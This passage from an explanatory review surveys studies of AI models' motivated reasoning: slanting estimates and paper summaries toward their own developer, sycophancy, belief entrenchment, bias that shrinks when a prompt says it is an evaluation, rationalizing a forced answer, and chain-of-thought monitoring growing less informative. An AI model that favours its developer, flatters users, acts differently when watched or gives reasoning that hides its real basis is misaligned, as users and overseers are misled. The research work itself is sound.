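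GPT-5.5 remained biased even at a very high effort setting, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and its choices. Giving it a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second lowered the correlation only to 0.53. The model could have chosen fairly by deciding in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity, but it often read the clock first and chose the rule afterwards. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14, probably because heads for the first activity and tails for the second is an obvious rule. More reasoning thus seems to help less when the model can choose the rule after seeing the result.

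The ratings may partly reflect what a model judges to be good for the user, rather than its own preferences. Betley and colleagues asked separately about what is good for the user. The original ratings usually predicted the choices better than these scores did, but the two sets of scores were too similar to rule out this explanation.

### Questions about the model's own developer

The donation bet is artificial, so Betley and colleagues also wrote questions that a user might ask. In one, the user was considering investing in a named AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was another company. The difference was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Two GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1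 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

A model might reasonably interpret this as a question about the named company's prospects, but that reading is unlikely for another of the questions. In that one, the user quoted a social media post that doubted whether language models would lead to human-level AI and tagged a company at the end. The user then asked how likely it was that any company would succeed with language models. Claude Opus 4.7's answer was 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini's was 3.9 points lower when it tagged Google. These effects are much smaller than the shifts in the donation bet, and the researchers needed thousands of answers to measure them.

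The last of these questions was about choosing between an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller one at another. The user asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. All the Claude models tested made the research sound more favourable to leaving the current job when Anthropic made the offer than when the user already worked at Anthropic.

With Claude Fable 5, the researchers traced this partly to a paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. The model cited the paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model's summaries also made the paper sound more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. This resembles the one-sided memory search that Kunda described in people. Because the paper is real and relevant, a user would struggle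 to notice the bias from a single answer.

Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 58% of its chains of thought when Anthropic was making the offer, while the other models did so less than 1% of the time. A warning like this is useful, but the user can't learn from it which papers the model left out.

### Influence and motive

Paired prompts can show that a company's name or the direction of a bet influenced a model, if there are enough answers to rule out chance. Showing why the name or bet had that effect is much harder.

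Betley and colleagues infer a model's values partly from the pattern of its biases, but variations on the donation bet show how uncertain that inference can be. In one version, the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked if the estimate fell on the wrong side. All four models tested were at least about as biased in this version as in any other. When the alternative to a good cause was another round of beers, only Gemini was biased. A preference for helping good causes does not explain these results well, and the models may have a stronger preference for preventing harm or embarrassment. Claude models also leaned towards letting the user, rather than the friend, choose the charity, which looks more like sycophancy than morality.

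The bias also depended on the setting. When the prompt began with a statement that it was part of an evaluation, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat product more than halved the bias in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so users of that product may see less of it. This does not rule out a motive, since people also behave better when they know someone is watching. But a preference inferred from one prompt may not guide the model in other settings.

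A learned habit could produce the same results. Developers train models to override instructions in some cases, for example by refusing dangerous requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effects of this training may extend to cases where moral considerations should not affect the answer. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on a single estimate, but it matters more for predicting other behaviour, because a model with a general preference for its developer might also favour that company's systems when monitoring or grading them. Betley and colleagues found some signs of this in a grading experiment.

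### Two comparisons with human bias

Psychologists often attribute people's biases to quick, intuitive judgment, which slower thinking can correct. If reasoning models worked the same way, more thinking should make them less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this in October with 30 management decisions and seven models. Each decision had a plain version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

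The models answered on numbered scales. Kraishan divided the average shift between the two versions by the range of the scale, so a move from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale scored 0.2. The score was positive if the models moved in the same direction as people and negative if they moved the other way.

Ignoring direction, the reasoning models' shifts were on average 0.031 larger than those of similar models that answered without reasoning. The 95% confidence interval was −0.010 to +0.074, so the reasoning models' shifts could truly be the same size on average or slightly smaller. No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned for longer.

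The experiment provides little evidence about long deliberation, however. Kraishan let the models reason for up to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but they often used far fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit, so their amount of reasoning did not vary much either. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best test because its reasoning increased with the limit. The size of its bias stayed about the same.

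Only anchoring clearly matched the human pattern, averaging +0.163 and appearing in all seven models. Framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses, was clearly reversed, at −0.336. Confirmation bias and the tendency to persist with a failing investment were also reversed in every model, but each bias was tested with only five decisions, so those reversals could be due to the choice of examples. Of the six biases, these two are the closest to motivated reasoning. Anchoring is further from it because seeing an irrelevant number doesn't give people a reason to want a particular answer.

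To test motivated reasoning itself, Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions in each of their four political studies by how much people supported a policy, or by how much their support changed, and checked whether the models produced a similar ranking. Their measure is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The match was weak and inconsistent. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 0.53 on a study of an energy law but −0.26 on a study of oil drilling and immigration.

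The researchers excluded 18 of the 40 possible comparisons, 11 of them involving reasoning models, because more than 10% of the model's answers were missing in at least one condition. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough to stay in all four studies, so there is little evidence about stronger models. A model that declines to give a political opinion may be following its training on controversial topics, so its refusal reveals little about how it would reason if it answered.

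The models' opinions also followed their assessments of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the two studies that measured both, people usually supported the policy more in conditions where they found the supporting arguments stronger. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.90 for people, and 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini, the most consistent of the models with results in both studies. An AI judge with this weakness might rate one side's arguments as stronger and still prefer the other side.

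Pate and colleagues contrast their findings with those of earlier studies in which models did show human-like motivated reasoning. Those studies gave the models a persona, such as a political affiliation or an occupation with a goal. Assigning a model a side may therefore produce a bias that a cue meant for human partisans does not.

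## Measurements of how AI models change their stated beliefs

Paired prompts reveal a bias only when the experimenter already suspects a cause, such as a user's opinion or a bet, and can add or remove it. But a model may also stick to its first impression without any such cause in the prompt. To detect this, researchers record the model's stated confidence at several points and check whether it changes in ways that a fair reasoner's would not.

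### Why a change of mind should be unpredictable

A rational reasoner can expect to change their mind, but the average change they expect in their confidence must be zero. If they knew that tomorrow's reading would make them more confident, they would already have a reason to be more confident today.

In an example from Tappin and colleagues, Jane is 60% sure that a statement is true and is about to see a signal, either TRUE or FALSE, that is right two-thirds of the time. She has a 53% chance of seeing TRUE, which would raise her confidence to 75%, and a 47% chance of seeing FALSE, which would lower it to 43%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, equals her initial 60%.

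Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test for belief entrenchment on it. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for four statements:

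| Prior belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

Each time the prior goes up by 0.2, the change goes up by 0.04, so M = 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. The model became more confident in whatever it already leaned towards. If the four changes had the opposite signs, M would be −0.2 and the beliefs would have moved back towards the middle, which could happen if the first answers were too extreme.

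If M is zero, the line predicts the same change in belief for every prior. This does not prove that the model is rational, because a model that never changes its mind, whatever the evidence, also scores zero, as does one that raises every belief by 0.1.

### Entrenchment in forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He and colleagues tested six models in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views), and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. A model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It had either no system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) or one with instructions to be critical of its prior opinion or to argue only for its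 existing belief.

GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. The table shows M per step when there was no system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting: chain of thought | Forecasting: debate | ChangeMyView: chain of thought | ChangeMyView: debate | Paper review: chain of thought | Paper review: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.044 | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.189 |
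| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | −0.093 | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | −0.020 | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.175 |

Across all three prompts, 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. These effects are small. If M is 0.1 and beliefs of 50% don't change on average, a belief of 70% rises by about 2 percentage points per step, although these changes can add up over several steps.

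Debate reduced entrenchment when all the conditions were analyzed together, but the benefit depended on the domain. In forecasting, chance could explain every debate score. In paper review, debate scored higher than chain of thought in 13 of 18 comparisons. Beliefs also moved less during debates, which pulls M towards zero even if the reasoning is no fairer.

Telling models to be critical of their own opinions hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt.

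DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others, which were all about equal. This is evidence against the prediction that better reasoners resist correction more, but it comes from one model, and He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically. In Kraishan's test of six other biases, DeepSeek R1 did no better than DeepSeek V3. Irrelevant details shifted R1's answers by an average of 0.275 of the scale, compared with 0.249 for V3, a difference that could be due to chance.

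### Innocent explanations for a positive score

A model can have a positive score simply because its first answers are underconfident. Suppose a model's first impression is right 90% of the time, but it gives a probability of 80% when it leans towards yes and 20% when it leans towards no. After checking its work, it gives 90% and 10%. The change is +0.1 at a prior of 0.8 and −0.1 at a prior of 0.2, so M = 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. That is higher than any score in He and colleagues' main results, even though the model only corrected its underconfidence.

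Accuracy can help tell the two cases apart. He and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and the cautious model's score improves from 0.10 to 0.09. If caution were the usual cause of a positive M, higher values of M should go with better forecasts.

In forecasting, He and colleagues found the reverse. With chain of thought, setups with an M of zero had a typical Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. At an M of 0.04, the typical score was worse than 0.25. Underconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation in forecasting. It remains possible on ChangeMyView, where M with chain of thought was highest on average, but there are no right answers to check. The link with accuracy did not appear in paper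 review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

Errors in measuring the prior lower M. If a first reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a drift back towards the middle. Suppose such errors account for 5% of the variation in measured priors and are unrelated to later errors. A perfectly fair model would then score −0.05, and a model whose true score is 0.10 would score 1.10 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.045. The real entrenchment could therefore be greater than measured. But GPT-4o rated all the steps of a chain together, so its errors probably carried over from one step to the next, which would make this effect smaller.

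It is also debatable whose beliefs the score measures, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer, starting with a probability before it had read any of the reasoning. M therefore partly reflects how far the text would shift GPT-4o's own estimate. Two human evaluators' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but the evaluators rated only 20 and 18 problems.

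This could explain why the only three negative chain-of-thought scores came from paper review with the one-sided prompt, which should have produced the most entrenchment. If a model argued only for a verdict that GPT-4o did not initially share, GPT-4o would have moved away from its prior, lowering the score.

### Debaters who both expect to win

Debate provides another test that doesn't require known right answers, because only one side can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each model gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory. The models wrote their opening speeches before seeing their opponents' arguments.

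Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate copies of itself. In one version, they also told the model in the prompt that it therefore had exactly a 50% chance of winning.

| Opponent | Average confidence after opening | Average confidence after closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.92% | 83.26% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.08% | 75.20% | 35.0% |
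| A copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.00% | 57.08% | 0% |

The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so they cannot both be 83%. Half of all debaters lose, so their average confidence should be 50%, even if some have good reason to be more confident, such as being stronger or having the easier side of the motion.

The rise during the debate is a separate error, because a fair reasoner should not expect to finish more confident than it began. The Martingale Score could fail to detect this rise, since M stays at zero if every debater's confidence rises by the same amount. The human debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study also persuaded themselves, but mostly while preparing. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. This is close to the models' opening figures, but the students' individual estimates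 varied far more.

The bets may not be exact probabilities, because the winner collected both bets, and under rules like these the best strategy is to bet everything or nothing. The prize in the study of human debaters, by contrast, rewarded honest answers. Still, the models' opening bets averaged exactly 50 when the prompt stated their odds, which suggests that they treated the bets roughly as probabilities.

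Prasad and Nguyen found no correlation between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores or whether it was a reasoning model. But the three reasoning models, o3-mini, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek R1, had the highest average opening bets against other models, from 77.5 to 79.1. When the prompt stated that their chance of winning was 50%, their confidence rose less than any other model's, by 0 to 2 points. This is weak evidence, since each model had only about a dozen debates in each setting, but it suggests that reasoning models may be better at applying a relevant fact than at thinking of it themselves.

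A prompt can also lead a model to consider the opposing case. When Prasad and Nguyen told models debating their own copies to consider why the opponent might win, the models' confidence rose by only 3 points, compared with 11 without that instruction. General advice to be critical, which He and colleagues tested, had much less effect, perhaps because it did not give the model a specific question to consider.

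### Keeping an answer and giving it up

The sycophancy experiments found that models often give up their answers under criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both this tendency and a tendency to hold on to initial answers in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and let it choose again. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

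When the other model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time if it was visible. Gemma was not merely copying the visible answer. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, it dropped the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time when the displayed answer was its own.

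Kumaran and colleagues also calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each option, and compared the changes in its confidence with Bayes' rule. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it about the right distance. For example, under Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should become 63% sure when a source with 70% accuracy disagrees. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and it would switch answers.

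The influence of a visible answer seems to have little to do with defending a conclusion. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. In 22 open models, the inserted word shifted the second answer, although the prompt contained no instruction to be consistent. Some of these shifts are reasonable because the answers are related. But much the same internal signal carried the effect across unrelated topics, which suggests a general habit of building on earlier text.

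AI models repeat their own wrong answers less often when they have relevant evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), four open models were given their own earlier wrong answers as confident suggestions. With no other evidence, they repeated the wrong answer in 95% of the cases where they gave a definite answer. With partial evidence that did not state the right answer, they repeated it in 53%.

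Discussion between models can correct errors, but it makes their confidence a less reliable sign of whether they are right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of two models debating questions about cause and effect, discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had been more than 90% sure of. But a model's confidence usually rose when its opponent persuaded it, and did not fall when it defended its original answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a Qwen model were only 1.4 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones after debating, compared with 4.2 points after each had checked its work alone. A judge would therefore learn little from a debater's stated confidence. Carro and colleagues found that judges who hear only one side can also become more confident even as their accuracy falls.

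Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared group discussions that reached the right answer with ones that reached a wrong answer. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both, at 35%. But models persisted with a mistaken view of the problem in 60% of the failed discussions and 8% of the successful ones. Some difference is inevitable, since a group that never abandons its mistake will usually fail. Increasing a group from three models to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting models look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

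### Whether more capable models update better

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of newer models. Its puzzles are about made-up things, so the models had no prior knowledge or preferences to protect. In a simplified version, a model learns that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, and concludes that Atool glows. It then learns something that either supports this conclusion or defeats it, such as that Atool is an exception. The paper measures bias as the model's accuracy after supporting updates minus its accuracy after defeating ones.

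On the puzzles about general rules with exceptions, extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 0.67 to 0.01. But GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.67 even though it is a reasoning model. GPT-5.1, which answered without extended reasoning, had the largest gap, at 0.94, and gave the right answer after only 3.5% of defeating updates. Model size had no consistent effect either. The gap fell from 0.60 in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 0.09 in the largest, but rose from 0.22 in the small Llama 3.1 model to 0.55 in the large one.

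The gap may not always reflect attachment to a belief. Sadhu and colleagues calculated it from cases where the model had just answered yes, so a model that always says yes would have the largest possible gap. The order of the questions also affected the gap. One Gemma model had no gap when it answered the main question before saying whether the update strengthened or weakened the conclusion, but a gap of 0.26 when the order was reversed.

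Some models correctly identified that an update weakened their answer but kept the answer anyway. GPT-5-mini correctly said that 95% of the defeating updates weakened the conclusion, but gave the right new answer after only 20% of them. This resembles a person protecting a cherished belief, though a model has no evident reason to prefer either answer to a question such as whether Atool glows. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't assume that a model has taken a correction into account just because it describes the correction accurately.

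## Training experiments and internal measurements of rationalization

Reasoning that led a model to its answer looks the same as reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already chosen. To show that a model is rationalizing, researchers have to find out whether the answer came before the reasoning. They can train a preference into the model before giving it something to reason about, or look for the answer in its internal activity before it writes anything.

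### Training a preference, then asking for the opposite

Howe and Carroll took the first approach with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the small model that they trained and then gave opposing principles. In each round of training, the model reasoned about every question and answered it 16 times, and the researchers trained it to favour its highest-scoring response over its lowest-scoring one. They used five settings:

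| Training rewarded | Principles asked for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Considering the user's intent and the risks |
| Recommending a safe, middling outcome | Recommending a gamble |
| Recommending a gamble | Recommending a safe, middling outcome |
| Recommending an immediate payoff | Recommending a larger, later payoff |
| Recommending a larger, later payoff | Recommending an immediate payoff |

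Over ten rounds of training, the model came to follow the principles less in every setting. It also reinterpreted them more, or played down inconvenient ones. In one case it justified writing a racist essay by suggesting that the essay would anger people, raise awareness and so lead to social change.

To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable Google model, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also rated 50 responses from one setting. The ratings matched exactly on 27 responses and were within one point of each other on 46. When the researchers grouped the ratings into 1–2 and 3–5, kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good, but it is with a single human rater. Gemini was also given the principles, so it may have rated some reasoning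 as motivated partly because it led to a forbidden answer.

One model was trained to prefer gambles and another to prefer safe outcomes, and each found reasons to recommend what it had been trained to prefer. The slant in their reasons therefore came from the training, not from one option having better arguments.

Although the preference clearly came before the principles, the model may still have reasoned its way to each answer instead of choosing the answer first and then justifying it. The training rewarded whole responses, including the reasoning, so the model may have learned arguments as well as conclusions. For example, if it had learned to write that money today is certain and money next year is not, that argument could have led it to choose the immediate payoff.

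The prompt may also have encouraged rationalization. In the four settings about choices, the model had to give its own view of the right answer before working through the principles, though Howe and Carroll point out that it had already read them. When they dropped this step and simply told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, but in most settings its compliance still fell during training.

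Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, with about 60 test questions per setting. All of the training pushed in one direction, which they doubt any leading developer would do, and they did not test training in which only a small share conflicts with the principles. The slanted reasoning persuaded a weak reader more often than a strong one. Only one model wrote that reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether a more capable model would rationalize more often or more convincingly.

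### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

If reasoning produces an answer, removing or changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut off the model's chains of thought after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In other tests, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from it.

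The results depended heavily on the task. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. Reasoning can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet algebra was the only task where the answers depended more on the reasoning.

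Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters usually relied on their reasoning less than the 13-billion model did, probably because they could not yet use it well. On addition problems, larger models depended less on written working, and all models depended on it less when the sums were easier.

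This evidence is about what models need to write down, not bias. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can explain why without having used the explanation to get the answer. But if a more capable model can answer more questions before it starts writing, more of its written reasoning could defend an answer it already has.

On harder tasks, later work found the opposite trend. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports tests of 25 open models on a problem that requires keeping track of a series of swaps. The researchers edited single steps in the models' written reasoning and checked whether the answers changed to match. More capable models followed the edited steps more closely. This is partly due to the test's design, since a model that can't carry out the steps can't work out the answer an edited step leads to. But among capable models, reliance on the written steps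 still rose with size on problems they had solved correctly before the edit.

The two results are consistent because the tasks differed in how hard they were for the models. Models with up to 14 billion parameters almost never solved problems with four or more swaps without writing out the steps, so they had no early answer to justify. Lanham and colleagues' largest model could answer the science questions at once. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, so one model might have to work out in writing an answer that another only has to explain.

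These comparisons are hard to repeat on the newest models. According to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), models often reason even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, and some leading models no longer let users switch reasoning off. Lanham and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the start of the model's reply themselves, so that it had to answer next.

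### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

A more direct approach is to look for the answer inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many questions, fit a simple statistical model called a probe to predict from them what the language model goes on to do, and test the probe on new questions.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the activity of five small models, each represented by thousands of numbers, just before the models began to reason about yes-or-no questions. To predict the answers, they built probes from the difference between the average activity before yes answers and the average before no answers. For example, if there were only two numbers, which averaged 3 and 1 before yes and 1 and 3 before no, a probe could predict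 yes whenever the first number was larger.

The next table shows the results for the largest of the five, Gemma 2 9B. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random question the model will answer "yes" above a random question the model will answer "no". Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
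| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the model most. This agrees with the experiments that changed the written reasoning. When a model needs to work something out, less of the answer is present at the start.

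To test whether this early activity affects the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the models' activity towards yes or no while the models were writing. This often reversed correct answers, more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible, but after the push it accepted the sentence and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, much like the abrupt switches in Feng and colleagues' study of sycophancy.

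The Messi example shows that a model can invent a premise to suit a conclusion that researchers imposed. It is weaker evidence about what models do on their own. The researchers were still pushing the model toward the conclusion while it gave its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than by making the model commit to a conclusion early.

A model also won't necessarily keep its early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms. The answers to these questions were almost perfectly predictable in advance, and the models gained little or nothing from reasoning about them.

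Cox and colleagues argue that committing to an answer early can be sensible, because a confident model would waste effort by deriving it again. If the model makes a mistake while writing, it may also do better to return to its original answer than to follow the mistake. When the original answer is wrong, the same habit leads to false premises or conclusions that don't follow. A more capable model's early answers would presumably be right more often, which would give a reader more reason to trust its answers but no more reason to trust its explanations.

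### Predicting that a hint will change the answer

An early answer is a sign of motivated reasoning only if something other than the evidence produced it. Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for such cases with their hinted and unhinted questions. They trained probes to predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted option, which they counted as a motivated response.

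The probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82, so they gave a useful warning but made many mistakes. For hints from an expert or in the question's metadata, the researchers excluded responses that mentioned the hint. They also compared motivated responses only with aligned ones, which would have matched the hint anyway. In that comparison, a probe applied before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after it had read all the reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

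These results suggest that something in the model already favours the hinted answer before the reasoning starts. But a probe could also succeed by detecting that the model is unsure, because an unsure model is more likely to switch answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test which features of the model's activity the probes used or whether those features cause the switch.

The label "motivated" also covers some corrected answers. The researchers hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, so a model that dropped a wrong answer for the right one counted as motivated. The motive is inferred from the fact that the hint changed the answer.

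The pattern of switching fits an explanation based on uncertainty fairly well. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems, which they could check, and switched much more often on common-sense questions. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the three models, gave the largest share of motivated responses. This is the opposite of a sophistication effect, but three models from different developers are weak evidence about the effect of ability.

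Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify, at different points in the reasoning, which option the hint had favoured. In one of the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing about halfway through, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it prepares its answer, even if it never mentions the hint.

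This U-shaped pattern comes from one model on one set of questions with one kind of hint. Probes could identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint at the end does not prove that the model used it.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) contains the clearest case of an answer coming before its reasons. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps behind individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to calculate 5 times the cosine of 23,423 and told it that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4.

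The model could not compute the cosine directly. Its internal activity showed that it divided the suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it was about to multiply the cosine by. It then wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The written steps went in the usual order from cosine to answer, although the model had worked backward from the suggested answer.

The researchers checked this by suppressing the activity that represented the 4, the 5 and the division, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, its reasoning sometimes wavered when the suggestion changed, but it always ended with the correct answer.

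A model unable to divide 4 by 5 might have written a cosine that did not lead to 4, which would have exposed the rationalization. If the model had been able to calculate the cosine, it could have rejected the suggestion. Greater ability could therefore make rationalizations more consistent on problems that remain too hard for a model, while reducing the number of such problems.

The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also knew what they were looking for, which makes the method look easier to use than it would be in an ordinary audit. They showed how the model rationalized, but could not explain why it used the suggested answer in the first place.

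### Reasoning models and unwritten reasoning

Models that reason at length often settle on an answer partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely several reasoning models were to give each answer after every step of their reasoning. The models typically moved between tentative guesses and then became confident in one answer, often in a single step. The remaining steps did not change the answer. Stopping the models at this point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with almost no effect on performance.

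The later steps may therefore be rationalization in the weak sense of adding reasons for a settled answer. But the earlier steps could still have produced that answer, which differs from a case where the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how often models start out committed to a wrong answer. This happened in 1–3% of responses from models without training in long reasoning, and in 12.4% of responses from the one reasoning model. The reasoning model more often moved towards its wrong answer gradually, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it kept revising its estimate of giraffe spots. Reasoning can therefore be slanted even when no particular answer is fixed in advance. However, when the prompt contained a cue, most of the written steps had little influence on the outcome.

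The higher figure for the reasoning model is some evidence that such models rationalize more, but one model is not enough to establish that training in reasoning was the cause. The model may have been more capable in general, and so able to reach more answers, right or wrong, without working them out. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, and had some success predicting its answers before it reasoned but little success changing them, perhaps because its early answers mattered less or because their method did not suit it.

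Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to January in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They concluded that the written reasoning of reasoning models reflects what influenced their answers more faithfully than that of comparable models without reasoning training, though still far from perfectly. The survey also describes research in which models rarely changed their answers when they re-examined their work. This could be a sign of entrenchment, or the answers may already have been right.

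Reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found it harder to detect problems by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. The small models in the swap experiment had to write their steps down, but a model that can do more of its reasoning internally has more opportunity to settle on an answer and explain it afterwards.

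Examining a model's internal activity would then matter more. Anthropic already uses tools that translate this activity into text to help monitor its deployed models, but according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

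## Tests of bias and self-preference in AI judges

Developers often have a language model grade its own work, for example when they train it or compare it with other models. Self-preference would distort the results. But a judge that often picks its own answers is not necessarily biased, because a stronger model's answers are often better.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

Suppose two judges each compare their own answers with those of a rival model. Each judge sees 100 questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right:

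| | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the judge's own answer is right | 80 | 40 |
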